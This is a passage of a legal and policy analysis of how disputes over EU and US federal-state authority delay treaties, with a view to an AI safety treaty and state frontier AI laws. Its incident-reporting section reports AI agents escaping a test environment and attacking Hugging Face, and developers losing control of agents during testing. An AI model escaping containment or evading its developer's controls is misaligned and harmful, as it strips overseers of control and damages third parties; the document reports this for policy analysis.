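The IAEA's effort in Euratom's non-nuclear states fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200, partly because two large plants closed. At one German uranium fuel plant, it fell from 450 to 65. The change took time, and in November 1993 the British energy minister, Tim Eggar, was still looking forward to the end of the negotiations on it (Hansard, 1993).

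Enlargement has caused smaller, recurring delays. Each new non-nuclear member of the EU has to join INFCIRC/193 through its own procedures. The Czech Republic entered the EU in May 2004 and had still not joined the agreement when the European Commission (2008) threatened to take it to court. It joined in November 2009, according to the IAEA's online list of additions to *The Text of the Agreement*. The delay did not interrupt inspections, because a new member's previous agreement with the IAEA continues until INFCIRC/193 replaces it.

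### Ruling 1/78

While the safeguards agreement was starting up, governments at the IAEA were negotiating another treaty to protect nuclear material from theft. Belgium used the Article 103 procedure to ask the Court of Justice whether Euratom's members could join the new treaty without Euratom.

In Ruling 1/78, on 14 November 1978, the Court held that member states could join the convention on protecting nuclear material only if Euratom also became a party for the matters within its powers. Rules on guarding nuclear material affected Euratom's safeguards and its role in supplying that material, the most sensitive forms of which it legally owns. Prosecuting or extraditing thieves was the responsibility of the states. Neither Euratom nor the states could carry out the whole treaty alone, so both had to take part in negotiating, joining and applying it.

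The Court added that Euratom and its members did not have to tell the other parties exactly how they divided their powers, only that the powers were divided. The details were an internal matter and could change over time.

The final text, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, requires slightly more. A regional organisation can join, but it must declare which of the convention's articles do not apply to it, and it gets no vote in addition to those of its member states. Euratom signed in June 1980 and ratified together with its member states in September 1991, more than four years after the convention had entered into force. The ruling had settled who could join, but it did not speed up the twelve national ratifications.

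### The Arms Trade Treaty: open to states only

The Arms Trade Treaty, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, admits only states, so regional organisations cannot join. It requires its parties to control the export, import, transit and brokering of conventional weapons, from tanks to pistols, and to refuse exports that would be used for atrocities.

Most of what the Arms Trade Treaty covers falls to national governments. EU members decide on their own military exports and coordinate them through a common position adopted under the EU's foreign and security policy. But parts of the treaty fell within the EU's exclusive competence, and for these the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 3 March 2014 authorising Member States to ratify* (2014) cites Articles 207 and 114 TFEU. Article 207 covers trade policy, including controls on arms crossing the EU's outer border for commercial purposes.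 The EU had passed a regulation on export licences for civilian firearms in 2012. Article 114 covers the single market, where EU directives govern the movement of firearms and defence products between member states.

This could have caused a deadlock, because the EU had exclusive power over part of the treaty but could not join it, while its members could join but had no power over that part. The Council of the EU's *Council authorises member states to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty* (2014) explains that the members needed an EU decision authorising them before they could ratify. They ratify "in the interests of the European Union" for the parts that belong to the EU, and in their own right for the rest. Ministers later kept the same option available for the AI convention.

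The dates of the steps come mainly from the European Parliament's procedure summary, *Arms Trade Treaty* (2014), and from EU Monitor's *Besluit 2014/165*, which covers the separate decision on signing.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Council authorises the Commission to negotiate on exclusive EU matters | 11 March 2013 |
| UN General Assembly adopts the treaty | 2 April 2013 |
| Council authorises member states to sign | 27 May 2013 |
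| Treaty opens for signature | 3 June 2013 |
| Commission proposes authorising ratification | 28 June 2013 |
| European Parliament consents | 5 February 2014 |
| Council authorises ratification | 3 March 2014 |
| Treaty enters into force | 24 December 2014 |

Signing was not delayed, because the authorisation came a week before the Arms Trade Treaty opened for signature. Ratification had to wait until exactly nine months after the opening. The Council had its draft decision ready by 17 July 2013, so most of the wait was for the Parliament. According to the European Parliament's record, its trade committee unanimously supported the decision in January 2014 and argued that quick ratification by all EU members would send a message to countries such as the United States. It limited its consent to matters under exclusive EU competence.

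The wait held some governments back. On 2 April 2014, a month after the decision and on the treaty's first anniversary, 17 member states deposited their ratifications, and several had probably been ready earlier. The wait probably did not delay the treaty's entry into force by much, because the 50th ratification it needed came in September 2014, more than six months after the EU's members were free to ratify.

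The authorisation allowed governments to ratify but did not require it, so each still moved at its own speed. The last EU members ratified in 2016, and all are now parties, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Control of arms export*.

The Arms Trade Treaty posed an easier problem than Euratom's, for reasons that have little to do with the legal device. Nobody disputed which parts of the treaty fell under exclusive EU competence, and because only states could join, there was no argument about whether the EU should join alone. All the governments wanted the treaty. It also has no inspectorate. Its parties report on their own arms transfers, so no EU body stood to lose work or authority to an international one. Euratom's inspectors did face that risk, and a European AI regulator might too if foreign inspectors came to check data centres.

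## The United States: federal treaties, state law and AI

No US state can hold up a treaty the way Wallonia held up the EU's agreement with Canada. The president makes treaties with the consent of two thirds of the senators present, and state governments have no vote. Article VI of the Constitution ranks treaties above state law. Congress can also pass laws on subjects that normally belong to the states in order to carry out a treaty, while Canada's Parliament cannot do the same on provincial subjects.

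The United States has nevertheless stayed out of many treaties that most other countries have joined. It faces a further difficulty on AI because three states have passed laws regulating the developers of the most capable models, while Congress has not. Politicians in Washington disagree about whether a federal law should override (pre-empt) the state laws. A binding AI safety treaty would have to accommodate the outcome of that dispute.

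### Missouri v. Holland

In 1913 Congress limited the hunting of migratory birds. Two federal district courts held that Congress had no power to do so, because wild game was a matter for the states. The government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect birds that crossed the border, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, to stop him from enforcing the new law.

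The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two in 1920. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, Congress could pass whatever law was necessary and proper to carry it out, even if it could not have passed that law without the treaty. Missouri relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. Holmes answered that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to make treaties and forbids the states to make them. He added that no single state could protect birds that spent only part of the year in its territory.

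A treaty cannot override individuals' constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Court held that an agreement with Britain could not take away an American civilian's right to a jury trial. Inspectors working under an AI treaty would therefore have to respect the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches.

Many treaties also have no direct force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whom state police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, and in 2008 the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. The Court accepted that the 2004 ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that neither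 the treaties nor the president's order made it binding on Texas without an act of Congress. Congress passed no such law, and Texas executed Medellín that August.

State governments and their allies in Congress never fully accepted *Missouri v. Holland*. In the early 1950s Senator John Bricker of Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to stop treaties from expanding federal power over the states. A weaker version fell one vote short of the required two thirds in the Senate in February 1954. To help defeat the amendment, President Dwight Eisenhower's administration promised not to join the human rights treaties that the UN was then drafting.

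### Bond v. United States

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. Over several months, Bond put toxic chemicals on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes's only injury was a minor burn to her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers almost any chemical that can cause death or harm unless it is used for a peaceful purpose. A judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

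The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2014. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, held that courts should not read a federal law as taking over the punishment of ordinary local crime unless Congress clearly says so. He did not think the convention required a federal prosecution, since Pennsylvania could punish Bond under its own laws. Reading the law narrowly let the Court avoid deciding whether *Missouri v. Holland* was right. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have held that a treaty cannot give Congress powers it otherwise lacks.

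*Missouri v. Holland* still stands but has less support on the Court than it once had. Doubt about the decision matters most for treaties on subjects that Congress could not otherwise regulate. In Bond's case, the government had given up the argument that Congress could pass the law under its power over commerce between the states, so the law rested on the treaty alone. AI developers sell their services across the country, so the commerce power would support most duties a safety treaty might place on them.

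### Why Washington cannot give orders to state officials

In 1993 Congress required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns until a federal system was ready. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, challenged the requirement, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Congress can regulate people and companies directly and override conflicting state law, but it cannot make state officers carry out a federal programme. The Court has never decided whether a treaty could justify such an order.

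The Court extended this principle in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Congress had barred states from legalising sports betting but had not regulated betting directly. The Court struck down the ban, holding that Congress may pre-empt state law only through rules that apply to private actors, either by imposing duties on them or by protecting their freedom to act. A federal law that barred states from regulating AI and set no federal rules in place of theirs could be challenged on this ground. Its defenders would argue that it gave developers a federal right to operate free of state rules.

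Congress usually gets around *Printz* by attaching conditions to federal money. The United States signed a Hague convention on collecting child support across borders in 2007, and the Senate consented in September 2010. State courts and agencies handle child support, so every state had to change its law. In 2014 Congress made the change a condition of federal money for child support programmes. An Idaho legislative committee rejected the bill in April 2015, partly because members feared that the state would have to enforce the rulings of foreign religious courts. The legislature passed it in a special session a month later, with the funding at stake. The United States ratified the convention in September 2016, six years after the Senate consented.

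### The Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements

Companies from different countries often agree in a contract which country's courts will hear any dispute. The Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements, finished in 2005, requires the chosen court to hear the case, other courts to decline it, and all member countries to enforce the resulting judgment. The United States helped write the convention and signed it on 19 January 2009, the day before President George W. Bush left office.

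Few people in the United States opposed the convention, but there was disagreement over who should write the law to carry it out, because state law largely governs the enforcement of foreign judgments. Some wanted a single federal statute that would apply identically everywhere. Others wanted each state to pass a uniform act, and in 2012 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, approved one. The State Department proposed combining the two, with the federal statute giving way in states that had passed the uniform act. The two sides could not agree on the details, such as which law federal courts should apply in disputes that would otherwise fall under state law.

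The convention entered into force in October 2015 between the EU and Mexico, and Singapore, the United Kingdom and Switzerland have since joined. The United States has not ratified it almost 18 years after signing, and no president has sent it to the Senate. This is partly because ratification has been a low priority, since American companies can instead use arbitration, which an older treaty covers well. But the main reason the government never finished its proposal is the argument over federal and state law.

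### Federalism or the two-thirds vote

Those two Hague treaties are technical. The table sets them beside better-known cases.

| Treaty | Outcome in the United States | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of court | Signed 2009, not ratified | Whether federal or state law should implement it |
| Child support | Signed 2007, ratified 2016 | Need for legislation in every state |
| Rights of disabled people | Senate voted 61 to 38 in 2012, too few | Two-thirds vote |
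| Nuclear test ban | Senate voted 48 to 51 in 1999 | Two-thirds vote; not even a majority |
| Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases | Adopted 2016, ratified 2022 | Need for a federal law first |

Opponents of the disability convention warned that it would let the UN interfere with homeschooling, which is a matter for the states. The Senate's draft resolution already contained a federalism reservation to address this. Such a reservation limits US obligations to those the federal government can carry out without taking over state powers. A federal clause in the treaty itself has a similar effect. The United States had attached a milder statement to the UN covenant on civil and political rights in 1992, explaining that state and local governments would carry out the parts within their jurisdiction, and a full reservation to a UN convention on organised crime in 2005. The disability convention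 still failed in the Senate, which suggests that for many senators federalism was one argument among several against a treaty they already disliked.

In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, the same vote by which the disability convention failed 19 years later. The outcomes differed because the president had submitted the trade agreement as a congressional-executive agreement, which Congress passes as an ordinary law by a majority in each house, rather than as a treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate. Federal trade rules reach far into state law, but state objections did not stop the agreement.

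The Kigali Amendment shows how the two obstacles can combine. It commits countries to cut hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. In 2020, a bill giving federal regulators the power to make these cuts stalled because John Barrasso, a leading Republican senator, wanted it to override stricter state rules, and others wanted to keep them. They settled on a temporary bar on state rules that covered only a few essential uses, and Congress passed the bill that year. After the law passed, American manufacturers lobbied for the treaty, and in September 2022 the Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27.

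The Senate's two-thirds vote is a larger obstacle than federalism for any treaty that divides Republicans and Democrats. Federalism has mostly delayed treaties on subjects that state courts and agencies handle. AI development is not such a subject, but federal pre-emption of state law has become as contentious for AI as it was for refrigerants, and disputes over it could delay the federal law that a treaty would need.

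### The states' laws on frontier developers

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 but has not ratified it. The binding American rules on the most capable AI models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the act, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

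New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the governor approved it on the condition that it be amended to bring it into line with California's law. The amendment was signed in March 2026. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed a third law on 7 July 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and its requirement for outside audits starts in 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

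The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026. The accounting firm KPMG lists the state bodies in charge.

| | California | New York | Illinois | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
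| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not enacted |

California and the federal draft both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

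The three laws may shape behaviour well beyond their own jurisdictions. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories for different approaches, but warns that they still disagree on definitions and scope, details that have often blocked legislation.

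### Washington's attempts to override them

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump then tried to curb those laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. The order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with listed laws, and asked the communications and consumer protection regulators to look for ways to pre-empt state rules. It also asked for a bill that would set one national standard but keep state laws on matters such as child safety.

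An executive order binds federal agencies, but it cannot by itself override a state law. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or an action authorized by one of them can do that. The Justice Department could argue that state AI laws burden commerce between the states, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2023 from pork producers challenging California's rules on how farmers in other states keep pigs. Illinois still added its law seven months after the order. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), still offered California advice on how to carry out SB 53.

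Companies have also challenged state rules on grounds that don't depend on whether the state or the federal government should regulate AI. In December 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued mainly that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets.

Congress took up the question again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would create federal duties much like the states' and, for three years, block any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. States could still enforce laws that apply to everyone, and could regulate how companies offer AI products after release.

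The draft's supporters and critics disagreed about how much state law it would pre-empt. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but concluded that its pre-emption made it harmful on balance. He would accept federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on the same subjects. He doubted that a court would read the draft so narrowly, because no earlier pre-emption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating". The sponsors' own account supports his doubt, since a list of pre-empted laws from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) includes AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, neither of which is mainly about catastrophic risk.

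On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It sets one national standard for transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risk, to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This is closer to Bullock's one-for-one trade. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI audits, welcomed the bill's narrower pre-emption in a statement collected by Capitol Releases.

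Senators were working on their own versions. In September, Stan (2026) described a draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senator Maria Cantwell had published a framework by early October. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argued that any such framework had to pre-empt state law because a mixture of state rules is costly and confusing.

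Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The drafts suggest a possible bargain, since Republicans who wanted pre-emption have accepted federal duties, and some Democrats have accepted pre-emption to get those duties. It resembles the bargain on refrigerants, but this dispute covers the core of the states' laws rather than a few special uses.

### One promise: reporting serious incidents

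A treaty could require each country to make its frontier developers report serious incidents to a national authority, which would share the reports with the other parties. Events in 2026 help show who in the United States could meet that obligation.

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face contacted the company, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

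California's SB 53 was the only frontier AI law in effect. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not think the attack met the law's threshold for a report. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regrets that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have covered some incidents that raised the risk of a disaster without causing harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*.

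California then used its general powers. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI subpoenas and in November sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment when CyberScoop published *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits had separately sued OpenAI and four other developers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Both suits rest on laws that apply to every business, which the June federal draft would have left in place. Pre-emption of SB 53 would therefore not end the states' role in investigating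 incidents, although a lawsuit months after an attack is a poor substitute for a prompt report.

A president could still tell treaty partners that the states would do the reporting, and attach a federalism reservation. The partners would then rely on three sets of definitions and deadlines, which state legislatures can change and Congress can override. Illinois and New York might also struggle to supervise companies based in California. Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can match the federal government's capacity for complex regulation.

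The reports would also have to reach Washington. Under SB 53, California may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. It is unsettled whether Congress could order it to, because the majority in *Printz* declined to rule on federal laws that only require states to provide information. SB 53 offers a better way to cooperate by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to recognise a federal reporting rule at least as strict as California's, which developers can then follow to meet the state requirement. A federal system could therefore spare companies from reporting twice without displacing the state law.

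**State agreements with foreign governments.** California could not simply make the promise itself, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. For compacts between states, the Supreme Court has read the same words narrowly, requiring consent only if a compact would increase state power at the federal government's expense.

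California linked its carbon market to Quebec's so that companies could use permits from either. President Trump's administration sued in 2019. A federal judge in California, William Shubb, ruled in 2020 that the agreement was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent, partly because California could leave it freely. He also rejected the claim that it interfered with the president's foreign policy. The government appealed but dropped the case after President Joe Biden took office, so no higher court has decided the question.

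A non-binding arrangement to share lessons from incidents with a foreign institution, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, would probably be lawful on the same reasoning. Sharing the reports themselves would be harder, because SB 53 lists the bodies that may receive them, including the governor and the federal government, but no foreign ones. A presidential objection would also carry more weight on AI than it did on carbon permits, because the federal government treats the most capable models as a matter of national security.

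**A federal law.** Congress could use its commerce power to require reports from every frontier developer in the country. The law would not depend on *Missouri v. Holland*, so the United States could still keep its promise if the Court overruled that case. After *Bond*, Congress would do well to define an incident precisely rather than copy a broad definition from the treaty, particularly if breaking the rule were a crime.

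Under the June draft, developers would report to CAISI, a federal office that tests AI models. The draft's definition of an incident does not require actual harm, so it could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face more easily than SB 53 did. It is narrower than SB 53 in one respect, because it leaves out models that deceive their developers. CAISI would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules. Federal officials would lead efforts to form coalitions with allied governments, which could provide a channel for sharing reports. The draft would let state attorneys general ask courts to enforce the federal rules. This is compatible with *Printz* because the attorneys general would be free to decline.

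Only the federal route covers every developer with a single rule, but it depends on Congress. A law usually needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, fewer than the two thirds needed to approve a treaty. If the United States signed a treaty before passing the law, the treaty might have to wait until the pre-emption dispute ended. Passing the law first would delay the treaty but leave senators less to dispute when they vote on it.

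A president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate, under existing presidential powers. President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way in 2016, and joined a UN convention on mercury in 2013 on the basis that existing federal law was enough to carry it out.

Existing federal law is not enough for incident reporting. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government before release. Companies could submit incident reports through a similar scheme, but OpenAI's dealings with California suggest that they may withhold the most important details. Two older statutes give the government some power to compel companies. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to order developers to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January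 2025. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock describes such powers as improvised and possibly open to legal challenge. Congress must also periodically renew parts of the Defense Production Act.

An executive agreement might weaken the state laws without replacing them. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The Court found that the law interfered with the president's agreement with Germany on compensation for Nazi victims. Developers could argue by analogy that an international agreement on AI incidents displaces SB 53's duty to disclose. The argument looks weak, because five years later, in the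 Texas case, the Court described such agreements as a narrow category with a long history of approval by Congress, used to settle claims against foreign governments. A president who wanted to keep the state laws could remove the doubt by stating in the agreement that it does not affect them.

The next president could also end the agreement. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. A partner that depended on American incident reports would have to plan for a similar withdrawal after any presidential election.

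## How much delay the disputes caused, and how much was politics

A dispute over authority delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada by three days. Another has helped keep the United States out of a convention on court judgments for almost 18 years. In the cases between these two, it is harder to measure how much delay the dispute caused, because treaties are usually late for several reasons.

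The table counts the months in which a government or the EU put off a step while the question of authority was still open. Most figures are upper limits on the delay the disputes caused, because governments that also disliked a treaty or gave it low priority would have taken some of that time anyway.

| Case | Who disputed authority | Stage | Months lost | What dropped out | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
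| AI convention | Commission and member states | Negotiation | About 2 | Nothing clearly due to the dispute | Limited mandate, then EU-only signature |
| Marrakesh Treaty | Commission and member states | Ratification | Up to 44 | Nothing | Court allowed the EU to join alone |
| Singapore | Commission and member states | Before signature | About 33 | Investment protection, moved to a second treaty | Court opinion, then a split |
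| Canada (CETA) | Wallonia and other Belgian governments | Signature | 3 days | Nothing from the text | Belgian declaration |
| Mercosur | European Parliament, Poland | After signature | None for the trade rules; 18 or more for Parliament's vote | Nothing | Two cases pending |
| Istanbul Convention | Member states, Commission and Parliament | Conclusion by the EU | Up to 52 | For the EU, most subjects outside criminal justice and asylum | Court opinion, then a majority vote |
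| Doha Amendment | Poland | Ratification | Up to 29 | Nothing | Other governments stopped waiting |
| Paris Agreement | EU lawyers doubted separate ratification | Ratification | None | Nothing | EU ratified first |
| Kyoto, Canada | Alberta and Ottawa | Implementation | None before ratification | Nothing | Canada withdrew |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Euratom's members and the IAEA | Drafting and ratification | About 8 of talks, plus part of the drafting | Any mention of Euratom | Joint inspection agreement |
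| Arms Trade Treaty | Nobody | Ratification | 9, waiting for EU authorisation | Nothing | Council authorised member states |
| Choice of court, US | Supporters of federal and of state law | Implementing law | Up to 214 so far | Nothing | Unsettled |
| Child support, US | State legislators | Implementing laws | Up to 72 | Nothing | Congress made funding conditional |

The disputes delayed treaties more often than they changed what the parties promised each other. But the Singapore negotiators moved a whole subject to another treaty, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's drafters left Euratom's name out of the text. Most of the other disputes affected who joined, when they joined, or which parts of the treaty they joined.

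Treaties that hardly anyone opposed help show how much delay an authority dispute causes by itself. The Singapore figure is the most reliable, because the Court case and the redrafting that followed account for all of it. Together with Marrakesh, it suggests that a serious competence dispute in the EU delays a treaty by around three years even when governments support it. The choice-of-court convention in the United States shows that the delay can last much longer if no court can settle the question.

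Portugal's objection to the AI convention caused no delay, because Portugal did not oppose the convention itself. Poland also raised the issue of competence over the Doha Amendment, but its main concern was probably coal, and other governments were willing to wait for Poland.

### From signature to entry into force

If approval in every member state is the main cause of delay, EU-only agreements should enter into force much faster than mixed ones. The next table shows the number of full months between signature and entry into force for eleven EU agreements. Some of the dates come from *International Investment Agreements of the European Union*, an encyclopedia list current as of March 2026.

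| Agreement | Type | Signed | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, trade | EU-only | December 2023 | July 2024 | 6 |
| Angola, investment facilitation | EU-only | November 2023 | September 2024 | 9 |
| New Zealand, trade | EU-only | July 2023 | May 2024 | 9 |
| Singapore, trade | EU-only | October 2018 | November 2019 | 13 |
| Vietnam, trade | EU-only | June 2019 | August 2020 | 13 |
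| Chile, interim trade | EU-only | December 2023 | February 2025 | 13 |
| Georgia, association | Mixed | June 2014 | July 2016 | 24 |
| South Korea, trade | Mixed | October 2010 | December 2015 | 62 |
| Singapore, partnership | Mixed | October 2018 | February 2025 | 76 |
| Central America, association | Mixed | June 2012 | May 2024 | 142 |
| Chile, advanced framework | Mixed | December 2023 | Not by March 2026 | More than 26 |

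The slowest EU-only agreement took about half as long as the fastest mixed one. But eleven hand-picked agreements are too few for a reliable average, and the mixed ones are also mostly older and cover more subjects. Van der Loo (2018) counted 34 mixed agreements signed since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009. When that count was made, every EU trade agreement signed since Lisbon was mixed, except the one inside the association agreement with Kosovo.

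Singapore provides a fairer comparison, because the EU signed three agreements with it on the same day. The EU-only trade agreement took 13 months to enter into force. The mixed partnership agreement, on political cooperation, took more than six years, according to *EU Singapore Partnership and Cooperation Agreement*, a record from Malta's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The record gives the same date for entry into force and for Malta's ratification, so that date may apply only to Malta. The third agreement, on investment protection, is still awaiting national approvals.

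For companies that trade, the gap is much smaller, because the EU usually applies its part of a mixed agreement provisionally. Chamon (2020), in *Provisional Application of Treaties*, calls this a "quasi-automatic corollary" of signing a mixed agreement with one partner. The trade rules in the South Korea agreement took effect within nine months of signature and those in the Canada agreement within eleven, about as fast as in the EU-only agreements. The delay affects the parts the EU cannot apply by itself, such as investor tribunals.

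Provisional application also makes it harder for a government to use its veto later. The Italian government that took office in 2018 included parties that had opposed the Canadian agreement, but its ministers soon moved from talk of a veto to narrower complaints about protected food names. *No Easy Exit* attributes the change to the difficulty of leaving an EU policy that is already in place.

Treaties are also slow where no lower level of government has a vote. World Economic Forum (2016) gives Peterson Institute figures for 20 bilateral American trade deals, none of which needed approval from the states. On average, they took a year and a half to agree and more than three and a half years to reach implementation, so about two years passed after agreement.

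Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists 50 multilateral agreements. The 29 on intellectual property took an average of 4.13 years to enter into force. The other 21 averaged 3.42 years, but half of them took less than 1.86 years. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention about two and a half years ago, so the convention is slower than the typical treaty among those 21 but not yet unusually late.

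### What the statistical studies found

In *Seeking Domestic Approval*, Wüthrich (2020) studied how long governments took to ratify 270 trade agreements concluded after 1990. He used a Weibull survival model, which estimates the chance that a government will ratify at each moment, given that it has not yet done so. The model allows that chance to rise or fall steadily over time.

Stricter formal requirements for ratification at home and a larger number of partner states made the process longer. Neither the depth of the agreement nor the number of veto players (political actors who can each block a policy change) had any effect. Wüthrich suggests that negotiators anticipate trouble at home and write agreements that will pass, but they cannot negotiate away the formal steps.

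This supports the legal explanation, since a mixed agreement involves more formal steps and more states. The evidence is still indirect, because Wüthrich measured the requirements that governments face, not disputes over which level of government has to meet them.

Studies of other treaties give politics a larger role. *Delayed Ratification* (2011) examined investment treaties between pairs of countries. Both governments ratified about half of them within two years of signature, but at the end of 2005 a quarter of all signed treaties, more than 600, had not entered into force. The study's tests generally supported the idea that domestic limits on a country's leader help explain why some treaties took longer than others. Wüthrich found no such effect from veto players in trade, so the evidence on political opposition is mixed.

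*Duration of the legislative approvals of international agreements* (2024) followed every agreement signed in South America's Mercosur bloc between 1995 and 2019 as it went through the legislatures of four member states. It found that the division between government and opposition drove how legislators behaved. An agreement can therefore be delayed because the governing coalition is weak, whatever the constitution requires.

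*Federal Institutions and Policy Stability* (Daehler, 2014), a master's thesis on 20 wealthy countries, found that federal institutions act as important veto points and affect how likely a policy is to change. The thesis covered ordinary laws, not treaties, and the effect probably varies between federations, since Canada's provinces can refuse to carry out a treaty while American states have no vote on one.

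### The Istanbul Convention as a test

Governments that dislike what a treaty requires can also use disputes over legal authority to delay it. The Istanbul Convention on violence against women is the best test of this, because the Court of Justice settled the legal question partway through the delay. If the law was the obstacle, the EU should have moved to join soon after the ruling, whereas opponents who were using the law to stall should have found another way to hold out.

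The Council had long tried to have the EU and its member states act together on mixed agreements. It adopted "hybrid acts", single decisions made jointly with the member states' governments, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against them in 2015. It then began checking, before its own vote, that every member state agreed to be bound. The Commission told the Court that this check blocked many proposals "even though the required qualified majority would clearly be reached".

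Governments that defended the practice had a serious argument that, if a member state stayed out of the convention, the EU might have to answer for duties that only that state could perform. The convention mixes EU and national powers in the same articles, and under the law of treaties neither the EU nor a member state can excuse a breach by pointing to how they divide those powers. Austria replied that the practice gave little security, because a national parliament could still reject the convention after its government had agreed, and a state could withdraw later.

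The Court rejected the argument about liability. In a mixed agreement, each party acts only within its own powers, so the EU can join even if some member states decide not to. The Council of Europe knew that the EU's powers were limited when it opened the convention to the EU, and the EU could add a declaration explaining those limits.

The Court let ministers choose whether to wait, as long as they did not require every government's agreement. The EU treaties set no deadline for the Council's decision, so ministers may keep talking to win a larger majority or closer cooperation. But the Council's rules allow any member state or the Commission to ask for a vote.

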